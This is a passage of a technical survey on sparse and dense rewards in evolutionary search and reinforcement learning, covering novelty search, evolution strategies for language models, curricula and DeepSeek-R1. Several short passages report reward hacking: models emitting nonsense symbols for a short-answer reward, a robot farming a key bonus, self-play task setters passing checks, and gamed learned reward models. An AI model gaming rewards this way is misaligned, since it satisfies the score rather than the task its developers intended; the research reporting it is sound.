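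An organism with even one wrong gene can never succeed, so it scores 1. Only about 3 in 1,000 organisms start without a wrong gene. Among these, the average score depends on how many genes are already right:

| Right genes | Undecided genes | Average guesses needed | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 15 | 32,768 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 | 7.9 |
| 15 | 5 | 32 | 19.4 |

Learning turns the single target into a graded score, so selection can favor organisms whose genes bring them closer to it. The organisms passed on their genes but not what they learned, yet the wrong genes had almost disappeared within 50 generations. Many undecided genes remained, because an organism with five of them scored nearly the maximum of 20.

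Learning within a lifetime greatly reduces the number of organisms needed, but not the number of guesses, since one generation can make a million guesses, about enough to try every setting once. It therefore helps with a sparse reward if a guess takes much less compute than a new organism.

### Selecting for novelty

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) removed the goal from the score. Simulated robots were evolved to cross a maze in which some dead ends lie close to the goal. The ordinary fitness function scored a robot by how close to the goal it finished. Novelty search instead scored it by how far it finished from the nearest finishing points of other robots, including archived earlier ones. A robot that stopped in a dead end where many others had finished scored badly, even if it was right beside the goal.

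On the hard maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs. Selecting on distance-based fitness, a dense score, succeeded in 3, no better than picking parents at random, which succeeded in 4.

But the maze suited novelty search. A robot's finishing point is only two numbers, and the outer walls limit where it can go, so a search that keeps reaching new places is likely to reach the goal eventually. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could get high novelty scores by wandering into empty space. Novelty search then succeeded in only a few percent of runs, not significantly more often than distance-based fitness.

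Cuccu and Gomez (2011), in *When Novelty Is Not Enough*, tried a task with many more possible behaviours. Novelty alone had no advantage over ordinary fitness on that task, although combining the two helped. Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019), in *Novelty Search*, argue that novelty search comes close to sampling all possible behaviours evenly in the long run. If that is right, the compute it needs depends on how many behaviours there are to sample, which depends on how the designer describes behaviour. A designer who describes a maze robot's behaviour by its finishing point has already supplied useful knowledge about the task.

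### Making the task harder in stages

Gomez and Miikkulainen (1997), in *Incremental Evolution of Complex General Behavior*, changed the task instead. They evolved a predator to catch moving prey. Evolution against fully capable prey stalled at a low score, according to Matteini (2015) in *An overview on automatic design of robot controllers for complex tasks*. Gomez and Miikkulainen then set up a sequence of eight tasks, starting with prey that stood still and ending with the fully capable prey. Fitness dropped at every switch and then recovered, including on the final task. According to Duarte and colleagues, the resulting predators were also more efficient and behaved more generally than those evolved directly on the final task.

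Training in stages can save a lot of computation. Matteini describes an experiment by Bongard in which legged robots needed 30 hours of processor time to learn to approach a light. Starting with legless bodies and adding legs later cut this to less than 10 hours. But Duarte and colleagues mention an experiment by Christensen and Dorigo in which neither simpler surroundings nor separate subtasks helped. The robots were connected and had to approach a light while avoiding holes. Such a task may be hard to divide into useful stages.

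Duarte and colleagues had a robot leave a room, find a teammate in a maze and lead it back. They divided the task into parts and evolved a controller for each, then evolved another network to switch between the controllers, scoring it on whether it chose the right one at each stage. The final robot completed the task more than 90% of the time. The designers had to know what the right stages were, so this is closer to a process reward than to the single score that seemed to be enough for evolution.

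### Evolution strategies for language models

Since 2025, researchers have applied evolution strategies, a family of evolutionary algorithms, to language models with billions of parameters. In the version by Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, each round has four steps:

1. Make N copies of the current model and add small random noise εᵢ to all the parameters of each copy.
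2. Let each copy answer training questions, and record its reward Rᵢ.
3. Subtract the average reward from each Rᵢ and divide by the standard deviation, which gives Zᵢ.
4. Update the model's parameters θ by adding (α/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ, where α sets the size of the step.

The algorithm moves the model towards noise that raised the reward and away from noise that lowered it. Each copy contributes one number, so the algorithm doesn't have to divide credit among the tokens of an answer. Qiu and colleagues used only 30 copies, whereas earlier work used 10,000 or more with far smaller networks.

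*Agentic ESOpt* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect evolution strategies to have an advantage over policy-gradient methods when the reward comes late. The argument comes from a 2017 paper by Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI. A policy-gradient method multiplies the result of an attempt by a sum of terms, one for each of the attempt's H actions. If these terms are roughly uncorrelated, the variance of the gradient estimate grows in proportion to H. An evolution strategy draws its noise once for the whole attempt, so it has only one such term, however long the attempt is. The argument assumes that no single action has much influence on the result and that the result varies about equally under both methods.

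Zheng and colleagues tested this on Sudoku puzzles with 5, 10 or 15 blank cells. A language model filled in at most one cell per turn and received a reward only for a complete solution. They compared their evolution strategy with GRPO and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that also learns to estimate the value of each situation.

| Blank cells | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
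| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 64% | 91% | 85% | 90% |
| 10 | 31% | 56% | 68% | 63% |
| 15 | 10% | 0% | 41% | 53% |

The evolution strategy used slightly less computation than GRPO at every length and was clearly ahead only on the longest puzzles, as the theory predicts. But each test set had just 32 puzzles, so the lead over GRPO at 15 blanks was four puzzles. That lead also depended on gradually reducing the noise during training; with constant noise, the evolution strategy solved 43%, about the same as GRPO.

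### When successes are rare

The variance argument concerns delayed rewards and does not help when almost every attempt fails. Both methods multiply their updates by differences in reward, so if all the copies score zero, the updates are zero and the bootstrap problem returns.

Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, calculate how many copies avoid this. They use pairs of copies, adding the noise to one and subtracting it from the other. If both copies in a pair get the same number of questions right, the pair provides no information. When this happens with probability q, the chance that all N pairs are uninformative is

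q^N.

Cho and Han measured q on mathematics problems for three models that already solved between 31% and 64% of them. Five pairs or fewer were enough for a 95% chance of at least one informative pair. A denser reward, based on how much probability the model gave to the correct answer, practically never produces ties, so one pair is enough. This supports the claim that a denser reward allows a smaller budget, though the difference is small for capable models. They also found that training with two pairs failed mainly because dividing by the standard deviation turned tiny differences in reward into full-sized updates. Without that division, accuracy no longer collapsed.

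Weaker models need many more copies. If a model solves one problem in 1,000 and the noise leaves that rate unchanged, it takes about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of at least one success. At 16 problems per copy, that requires 94 pairs of copies instead of five or fewer. Sampling the original model 3,000 times gives the same chance, so evolution has no advantage here.

It can have an advantage if the noise makes some copies better at every step of a task and others worse. In the earlier ten-step example, correlating mistakes in this way made complete success far more likely without changing the average accuracy. Whether random noise produces such differences in a real model is an empirical question.

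Qiu and colleagues give a similar explanation for their most striking result. They trained models on Countdown, a task that involves combining given numbers into a target number. Their smallest model, with half a billion parameters, initially solved 0.1% of the problems. With the same number of evaluated answers, PPO and GRPO raised this to at most 0.5%, while the evolution strategy raised it to 14.4%. The evolution strategy also outperformed both methods on the six larger models.

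Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) repeated the Countdown comparison with two of the same models and got the opposite ranking on both (*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*).

| Model | Before training | Evolution, Qiu | GRPO, Qiu | Evolution, Abdi | GRPO, Abdi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.7% | 37.3% | 14.8% | 53.0% | 56.4% |
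| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.4% | 16.8% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 37.6% |

GRPO's results differ more between the two papers than the evolution strategy's do, which suggests that much of the evolution strategy's original advantage came from how Qiu and colleagues had set up GRPO. Across four mathematics and reasoning tasks, Abdi and colleagues found that GRPO did better in seven of eight comparisons, usually by a few points. They also show that GRPO can learn from a very low starting success rate. They did not test the half-billion-parameter model, so Qiu and colleagues' result on it remains the best evidence that the evolution strategy can learn from rarer successes than GRPO can.

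The comparison also depends on what counts as an equal budget. Evolution strategies save memory because they don't need backpropagation, the calculation of how each parameter affected the output. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, save more by building the noise for each weight matrix from two thin matrices, so the copies can share most of their computation. On one graphics processor, their method, EGGROLL, could generate 1,024 answers at once, compared with 64 for GRPO. In the same time, it reached 35% on Countdown, compared with 23% for GRPO. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, then halved the number of evaluations for each random direction, which improved results in 11 of 14 settings at equal training time.

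Evolution saves memory, but it can take far more compute than gradient training. When Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch to predict text, the run with their largest population, about a million, took around 180 times as many processor hours as ordinary gradient training. Text prediction gives feedback on every token, and gradient training can use that feedback directly. Evolution is more competitive when the reward is a single number at the end, because policy-gradient estimates are then noisy too.

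Evolution strategies probably tolerate long delays before a reward somewhat better than policy gradients do at an equal budget. The evidence that they tolerate rare successes better is much weaker and comes mainly from one small model on one task.

### Side effects of the search

Evolution strategies can also change abilities that the reward doesn't measure. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a model on four tasks in turn. The evolution strategy reached similar accuracy to GRPO but changed the parameters about 90 to 100 times as much. Scores on a general-knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy but rose to 78.3% with GRPO. Scores on an instruction-following test rose 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell 1.3 points with GRPO. Hoy and colleagues explain the large parameter changes as a random walk, in which noise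 that doesn't affect the reward accumulates because nothing corrects it.

Qiu and colleagues found a possible safety advantage of evolution strategies when they rewarded a model for short answers. Without a strong enough penalty for departing from the original model, models trained with GRPO sometimes gamed this reward by producing a few nonsensical symbols. Models trained with the evolution strategy did not do this in any run, even without a penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that averaging over noisy copies of the model favours solutions that still work when the parameters change slightly. That would discourage fragile ways of gaming a reward, but a robot that earns a bonus by picking up and dropping a key could probably keep doing so with slightly different parameters.

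## Curricula that leave the final reward sparse

Gomez and Miikkulainen's predator learned to catch fully capable prey by starting with easier prey, and its fitness function stayed the same throughout. Reinforcement learning can use a curriculum in the same way. The agent can succeed on the easier tasks and learn from them, so the reward can stay at 1 for success and 0 for failure even when the compute budget is small.

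*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, uses "shaping" to mean dividing a task into subtasks ordered from easy to hard, not adding extra reward terms. This usage follows research on human and animal learning.

### Learning ten steps backwards

In the earlier ten-step task, with four options at each step, a robot that guesses from the beginning needs about a million episodes for its first success. If the designer instead starts the robot with nine steps done, it has one choice left and earns the reward about one time in four. Once it has learned that choice, the designer starts it with eight steps done. Only one choice is new, so this stage also takes about four tries. All ten stages take about 40 tries, the same as with a reward for every correct step, although this robot earns a reward only for finishing.

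Later episodes are longer because the robot repeats what it has already learned. The ten stages take at most 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 220 moves, and a twenty-step task would take at most 840. The number of moves therefore grows only with the square of the number of steps.

Real policies don't learn each step perfectly. If the robot gets each learned step right 90% of the time, it still succeeds in about 10% of episodes at the start of the last stage. If it gets each one right only half the time, it succeeds about once in 2,000 episodes. The robot therefore has to learn each stage fairly well before starting the next.

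*Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) gives a general condition under which a curriculum reduces the work exponentially. Roughly, each stage must take only a root of the work that the whole task takes. The ten-step example meets this condition because the tenth root of 4^10 is 4.

### Starting near the goal

Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm that finds its own starting points:

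1. Put the robot in a state where it has already reached the goal. Let it act at random for a short time and save the states it passes through.
2. Train the policy from a sample of these states, mixed with some from earlier rounds so that it doesn't forget them.
3. Estimate the success rate from each starting state, and keep the states where it is between 10% and 90%.
4. Let the robot act at random from those states to find new ones, and return to step 2.

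They tested this on a simulated arm that had to put a ring on a peg or turn a key in a lock. Ordinary training, with starting positions spread evenly around the goal, succeeded about 10% of the time with the ring and 2% with the key, and only when the arm started very close to the goal. With the reverse curriculum, the arm learned to succeed from a wide range of distant positions. Without the filter in step 3, the method still beat ordinary training but learned more slowly.

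Florensa and colleagues also tried adding a penalty for distance from the goal. It made little difference on the ring task but considerably worsened results on the key task, in which the arm has to turn the key, push it and turn it back. A dense reward can therefore hurt performance even when the curriculum has already made success common.

The method requires one example of a goal state, a task that random actions can partly undo, and a simulator that can start the robot in any state. A robot could not find starting points for cracking an egg by acting at random on a cracked one. *Adaptive Curriculum Generation from Demonstrations for Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Control* (2019) points out that random actions may miss the difficult states even when a task is reversible. Chiu, Lee and colleagues add in *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation* (2021) that a biased set of starting points can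 slow the expansion away from the goal or make the policy overfit.

### Starting along a demonstration

A recording of a successful game can provide good starting points for training. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, recorded one 15-minute game, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. Their agent first played from near the end of the recording. Whenever at least 20% of its attempts matched the recorded score for the rest of the game, the algorithm moved the starting point back a little. Eventually the agent played from the beginning.

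The agent scored 74,500, compared with 71,500 in the demonstration. It was rewarded for points, not for copying the recorded moves, so it could pick up extra diamonds and use a key that reappears after a while. The researchers had not known that the key reappears. Salimans and Chen found that the demonstration was of no benefit unless they moved the starting point back gradually. An earlier project had started episodes from demonstration states without doing this.

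This curriculum avoided an exponential search, but training still took 50 billion frames and two weeks on 128 GPUs. The policy was also fragile, and its average score fell to 10,000 when the game randomly repeated a quarter of the agent's actions. The method worked much less well on two other Atari games, *Gravitar* and *Pitfall*.

Language models make this approach easier, because a model can start partway through a solution when given the text so far. In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) reveal part of a worked solution and let the model finish it. If the average reward for a problem is below a threshold, they reveal more of that solution next time. Otherwise they reveal less.

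They tested this on a puzzle in which a correctly formatted random answer is right about once in 65,536 attempts. After supervised training on 1,024 examples, ordinary reinforcement learning never earned more than the small reward for correct formatting. With adaptive hints, the same model learned the puzzle in under 700 updates. A method that weighted all hint lengths equally had reached a reward of only 0.8 after more than 16,000 updates. The hints did not help models that instruction training or pretraining had already prepared for most of the problem types, as one would expect if hints mainly make first successes possible.

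Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Before Breadth*, trained language-model agents on text-based household tasks and a simulated online shop. The agent first started near the end of recorded successful attempts, then from progressively earlier points. It then practised from the normal start, because an agent that has only trained along recordings has seen few of the situations its own choices lead to. Throughout training, the only reward was a 1 or 0 at the end of each attempt. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the agent completed 90.1% of household tasks and 80.2% of shopping tasks, compared with 72.8% and 56.8% for GRPO.

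This gain can't be attributed to the curriculum alone, because Du and colleagues also changed how training assigns credit. They scored the first part of an attempt by how often several continuations from its endpoint succeeded. The GRPO figures came from earlier papers, and the margins of error for the new method reflect repeated tests of one trained model, not repeated training runs.

### Letting the learner set the difficulty

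Self-play, which helped AlphaZero learn from game results alone, creates a curriculum without demonstrations or resets, because the opponent improves along with the agent.

In an asymmetric version, one policy, "Alice", sets tasks for another, "Bob". Florensa and colleagues tried this in a simple maze, with Alice choosing Bob's starting points. The method performed very poorly because Alice often settled on a narrow set of poor starting points.

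*Tool-R0* (2026) uses self-play to train language models to use software tools, without existing training data. A reward for setting tasks of suitable difficulty guides the curriculum. Smaller models stopped improving early, and they occasionally gamed this reward with tasks that passed the automatic checks but taught the solver little. A curriculum can therefore add a second reward that a model can game, even if it leaves the solver's reward unchanged.

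Other methods choose tasks by rule. Hindsight replay helps little if the places a robot arm reaches by accident are far from the ones the designer cares about. *Density-based Curriculum for Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Rewards* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm that selects goals the arm has rarely reached and that lie near the edge of the intended range. It uses these goals often at first and less often as the arm gets better at the intended goals. On five simulated tasks, the algorithm learned faster and succeeded more often than earlier methods.

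Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I*, prove that a language model can learn from fewer attempts by concentrating on problems it currently gets wrong. Let C measure how rarely the starting model produces correct solutions, and let ε be the target error rate. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the complexity of the model class, the number of attempts needed falls from C/ε to C + 1/ε. For C = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, this is a drop from 100,000 to 1,100.

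The C in the second formula is the number of attempts needed to get learning started, and choosing among the existing problems doesn't remove it. If the starting model succeeds once in a billion attempts, C is still about a billion. Training then requires easier problems, hints or a better starting model.

### When a model never succeeds

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* tests whether easier problems help when a model earns no reward. The model receives a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten points each, and has to write out the path from the centre to a given tip. The 1.5-billion-parameter base model never succeeded, and the four training methods described earlier did not help.

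The researchers also tried to keep the dense feedback from always being zero by estimating the value of each step with stronger models, which could solve 65% and 85% of these puzzles. Around half of the steps then received non-zero feedback, but the model being trained still never succeeded, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters. The researchers suspect that the stronger models were too different from the model being trained. They had to write their own code for several of the methods, so a better implementation might do better.

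They then went back to a plain outcome reward and mixed in easier puzzles:

| Easier puzzles added | Did the model learn the hard puzzle? |
| --- | --- |
| Five branches of five points | Yes |
| Two branches of five points | No |
| Five branches of two points | No |
| All three kinds | Yes |

A model trained on puzzles with two branches often checked only two branches before answering, even on the hard puzzle. When the training puzzles had branches of two points, the model learned to look up the answer in the list and never learned to backtrack. Puzzles with five branches of five points required the same skills as the hard puzzle, and a model trained only on these solved about 65% of the hard puzzles.

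A designer who mixes all the available difficulties doesn't have to guess which one will help. The experiment covers only one small model and one artificial puzzle, and the model must be able to solve some of the easier versions at the start. Within those limits, changing the tasks clearly worked, while making the reward denser did not. *What Broke & Why* recommends a similar remedy for its run of 156 steps without reward: an easier task, a curriculum, and a check before training that some groups of attempts contain both successes and failures.

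*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* presents a method for training models to solve mathematics problems beyond their current ability. In each of three rounds, the method samples 256 answers per problem to find problems the model rarely or never solves. The model trains on a teacher model's solutions to 20 of these, then undergoes reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. The share of test problems that the models solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher's solutions added new information, so this result doesn't show what choosing the problems would achieve on its own.

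### Chaining short problems

Working backwards requires a way to start the model near the end of a task. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) instead work forwards from short tasks to longer ones, each with a final answer to check. They chain primary-school mathematics problems so that each answer feeds into the next problem. The model sees the whole chain at once and earns a reward only if the last answer is right. It trains for 200 steps on single problems, then 200 on chains of two, and so on up to chains of five.

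The table gives the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model on chains of each length. The curriculum and the three alternatives used equal training compute.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
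| All lengths, mixed | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Curriculum | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

A model that solves 82.8% of single problems would solve about 68.5% of pairs if its mistakes were independent. It solved 35.1%, so chains must require something extra, such as keeping track of earlier answers. Practice on single problems barely improved accuracy on pairs. The curriculum also helped on harder problems, raising accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students, from 5.1% to 10.5%. Ordinary training on single problems raised it to 6.9%.

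The mixed-length model was trained on the same kinds of chains as the curriculum model, yet it ended up far worse than the untrained model. This suggests that something went wrong in training beyond a shortage of rewards, so the curriculum's advantage over mixing may be overstated.

Motwani and colleagues also prove that in a simplified theoretical model, a curriculum reduces the number of attempts needed from exponential to polynomial in the length of the chain. The clarity of each update depends on the number of attempts times the success rate. If training starts on the full chain, the success rate shrinks exponentially with length. With a curriculum, training moves to longer chains only when the model is reliable at the current length. An even chance of completing ten steps, for example, requires each step to be about 93% reliable. The number of attempts needed per update then grows only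 in proportion to the length.

In this simplified model, a reward at every step gives the same scaling as a curriculum, so the two are interchangeable ways to save compute. The proof assumes that each position in the chain has its own parameters, that the model doesn't forget earlier stages, and that the useful part of the update doesn't shrink too fast as a step becomes reliable. The experiments trained models on chains of at most five problems, which is too small a range to test the scaling.

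*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026), a sequel to the work by Rajaraman and colleagues, studies a learner that cuts a long problem into short ones, then combines what it learns from them to solve the original.

### Does the order matter?

A curriculum adds easier tasks and puts them in order. Several papers from 2026 separate the effects of these two changes, and the evidence that ordering helps is weak.

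In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained several language models on arithmetic and logic problems, either from easy to hard or in random order, with the same number of updates. They found no consistent difference between the two orders. On one type of problem, a 1-billion-parameter model went from 4% to 94% accuracy at the hardest training level with either order. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) found that random mixing beat a three-stage easy-to-hard order by 3.7 percentage points when complexity varied and 6.1 when depth varied. Going from hard to easy also did worse than mixing, but by less.

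In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a model trained on its own answers to logic puzzles improved slightly more when it started with the easier puzzles. Its score rose from 31.0% to 44.8% with that ordering, and to 41.2% when the puzzles were mixed together.

These results don't contradict the zero-success study, because random mixing also includes the easy problems. The models that Mordig and colleagues describe in detail could already solve some problems at the training levels, so they could earn some reward from the start. Easier tasks seem to matter most when the success rate is near zero, and their order matters much less once they are included in training. The mixed-length run by Motwani and colleagues is the main exception.

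*A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) also varied the training budget. It compared a generated curriculum of six environments with random sequences of six, at 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 steps per environment. The curriculum reached 100% success at every budget, while the random sequences never averaged more than 63%. Sorting the random sequences by complexity helped only slightly, so the choice of environments probably mattered more than their order.

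### Moving from sparse to dense rewards

*From Sparse to Dense* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2025) kept the task fixed and changed the reward during training. Agents first earned a reward only at the goal, then also received a potential-based reward for getting closer to it. Toddlers, who explore freely before they pursue particular goals, inspired this order. The researchers tried switching after about one, two and three twelfths of training, and also tested the reverse order at the same times. The table gives the best score among the three switching times (scales differ between tasks).

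| Task | Sparse only | Dense only | Sparse to dense | Dense to sparse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spacecraft landing | 142.5 | 139.7 | 168.9 | 142.4 |
| Cart with a pole | 0.1 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 1.6 |
| Robot arm | 0.0 | 64.2 | 94.2 | 0.0 |
| Playroom maze | 17.5 | 18.9 | 25.8 | 17.6 |

On the robot arm task, the sparse reward alone never worked, but starting with it and then switching to the dense reward gave the best result. Park and colleagues argue that early free exploration gives the agent varied experience and leads to policies that tolerate small changes in their parameters. But the result depended on when the switch happened, and at the two earlier switch times the arm scored about 65.6, almost the same as with the dense reward throughout. Reporting the best of three switch times also favours the schedules over the fixed rewards.

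Nelson and colleagues advise starting with a detailed fitness function, then switching to scoring only the result once some candidates can do the task. The dense-to-sparse results seem to contradict this advice, but Park and colleagues switched within the first quarter of training, when the arm may not have learned enough to earn the sparse reward.

### What a curriculum costs

Someone has to supply the easier tasks, the resets or the demonstrations. A simulator can start a robot arm with a key halfway into a lock, but a person may have to set up a real arm that way before every attempt. The methods of Amani et al. and Du et al. need a successful solution for each training problem. Motwani et al. could train with fewer long chains and more short ones, but they then needed more compute to reach the same accuracy.

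Measuring difficulty also takes compute. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* samples 256 answers with each of three random seeds, which can mean generating 768 answers per problem before a round of training begins. Florensa and colleagues save this compute by reusing the results of training attempts.

The choice of tasks also gives the learner information about how to succeed. In the ten-step example, a designer who starts the robot one step from the end puts it in a situation that guessing would reach about once in 262,000 attempts. Comparing the 40 tries with a million leaves out any work needed to find that situation. A fair comparison with reward shaping would count the designer's knowledge in both methods.

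It can also be hard to tell a curriculum from a process reward. *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (2026) divides a hard problem into subproblems and rewards the model for each one it solves. To discourage gaming, it gives no credit after the first mistake, so a model that solves the first, second and fourth of four subproblems earns credit only for the first two.

A curriculum that changes only the starting points has a guarantee similar to the one for potential-based shaping. Florensa and colleagues note that a policy that is optimal for one distribution of starting states is also optimal for any other distribution that covers the same states. But neither guarantee applies to a policy that is still imperfect when training ends. The model that learned to check only two branches picked up that wrong habit from the easier puzzles, even though its reward was correct throughout.

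## Language models trained on final answers

Pretraining, like a curriculum, can make early successes possible, but it does so without changing the tasks. A language model that has learned to predict many worked solutions already gives sensible next steps a high probability, so it solves some hard problems before reinforcement learning begins. Rewarding the final answer can then reinforce those successes, even if the answer comes thousands of tokens after the first decision.

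### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, made this approach widely known. DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying only reinforcement learning to a base model (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The base model had 671 billion parameters and had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including a lot of mathematics and code. Some of that text contained answers from OpenAI's models, so some of R1-Zero's skill may come indirectly from those models.

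Each training step worked like this:

1. The algorithm picked 32 questions with answers that a program could check.
2. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, each up to 32,768 tokens long (65,536 late in training).
3. A program rewarded each attempt for a correct answer and for putting the reasoning between the required markers.
4. GRPO compared each attempt with the average for its question and updated the model.

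R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. If every training question had been as hard for the base model as the average AIME question, about 93% of groups of 16 attempts would have contained both successes and failures at the start of training. Real questions vary in difficulty, which lowers that figure, but a 15.6% success rate is still far above the near-zero rates that make sparse rewards so inefficient.

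Apart from the markers, nothing about the reasoning affected the reward. Even so, the attempts grew longer during training, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches.

Guo and colleagues also tried a process reward model, a second model that scores the steps of a solution, but abandoned it. They found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether a step was right, because automatic labels were unreliable and people could not label enough steps by hand. They had also seen models game learned reward models in large training runs, and retraining the reward model to prevent this takes more compute and complicates the system. They concluded that the benefits were small compared with the extra computation, though they did not rule out process rewards in general.

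In this case, the dense feedback used up compute, and the base model succeeded often enough to learn without it. This doesn't support the claim that small budgets require dense rewards, which depends on dense feedback saving compute.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so the researchers trained the released model, R1, in four stages. They fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples, ran reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on a wider range of data, and ran a second round of reinforcement learning. They added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which slightly lowered performance. They also used learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, but only in the last 400 of the second round's 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward gaming.

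A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* called R1 "quite influential". Later projects have kept its rule-based checks, but some have made the reward denser. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes about 16,000 GPU hours of training for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from R1's outputs. Mathematics and science answers received a reward of 1 or 0, while programs received the fraction of test cases they passed. This partial credit only required running all the tests instead of stopping at the first failure. The researchers also added a penalty partway through training, when the model began repeating itself without ending its answers.

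### The same reward with different starting points

In DeepSeek's early experiments, the success of training with an outcome reward depended on the base model. Guo and colleagues first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Neither improved meaningfully on the AIME, and their answers tended to become repetitive as they grew longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more improved. The researchers attribute the difference to the models' capacity.

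Size can't be the whole explanation, because the same team later trained another 7-billion-parameter model, specialized in mathematics, that scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for its conventionally fine-tuned version. It may have differed from the earlier small model in other ways too, but the result suggests that relevant earlier training can make up for a lack of size.

Training on a stronger model's outputs worked better still. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on the AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when the researchers instead fine-tuned it on R1's outputs. A designer with little compute may therefore gain more by training on a stronger model's successful attempts than by using any reward, sparse or dense.

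In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared sparse and dense rewards on tasks with very different starting success rates. They trained a model to solve puzzles by generating videos of the solutions. In Maze, the video must trace a path to the goal. In FlowFree, it must connect pairs of colored points and fill the grid without crossing paths. In Sokoban, the video must show boxes being pushed onto targets. The model first learned to imitate solution videos, then trained with groups of 16 attempts.

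The dense reward for FlowFree was a weighted sum of four measures, including how much of the grid the paths covered. For Sokoban, half the reward depended on where the boxes ended up and half on the share of moves that were legal.

| Task | After imitation | After twice as much imitation | Success-only reward | Dense reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maze | 66.1% | 69.0% | 72.9% | 72.2% |
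| FlowFree | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 7.9% |
| Sokoban | 2.9% | 2.7% | – | 6.1% |

On Maze, the success-only reward did as well as the dense one. On FlowFree, the success rate stayed between 2.3% and 2.6% throughout training with the success-only reward, while the dense reward roughly tripled it. The two training budgets may not be equal, because Zhu and colleagues report the success-only results after 1,000 steps but give the length of the dense run as one pass through the training data.

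The paper attributes the FlowFree result to the lack of successes within groups. But if every puzzle had a 2.4% chance of success, about 32% of groups would have contained both a success and a failure, which should have been enough for the model to learn something. A likely explanation is that the model solved a few easy puzzles often and the rest almost never, so most groups still gave no training signal.

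Without a penalty for departing from the original model, training on the dense reward could produce implausible videos that satisfied parts of the checking program.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

An outcome reward can only reinforce successes the model already produces, so it might only make those successes more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A large k reveals abilities the model rarely shows.

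Trained models did better than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. Lucky guesses don't explain this, because researchers who read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest primary-school problems that it solved found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

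Average accuracy can rise while pass@k falls. Suppose a base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Its average accuracy rises from 11% to 45%, but its pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a small model. After training, the model solved 29 primary-school problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most probable token. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 random attempts at each. A single random attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time, so these problems were not very hard for the base model, and the test provides little evidence about problems near the limit of its ability. The paper also concludes that longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

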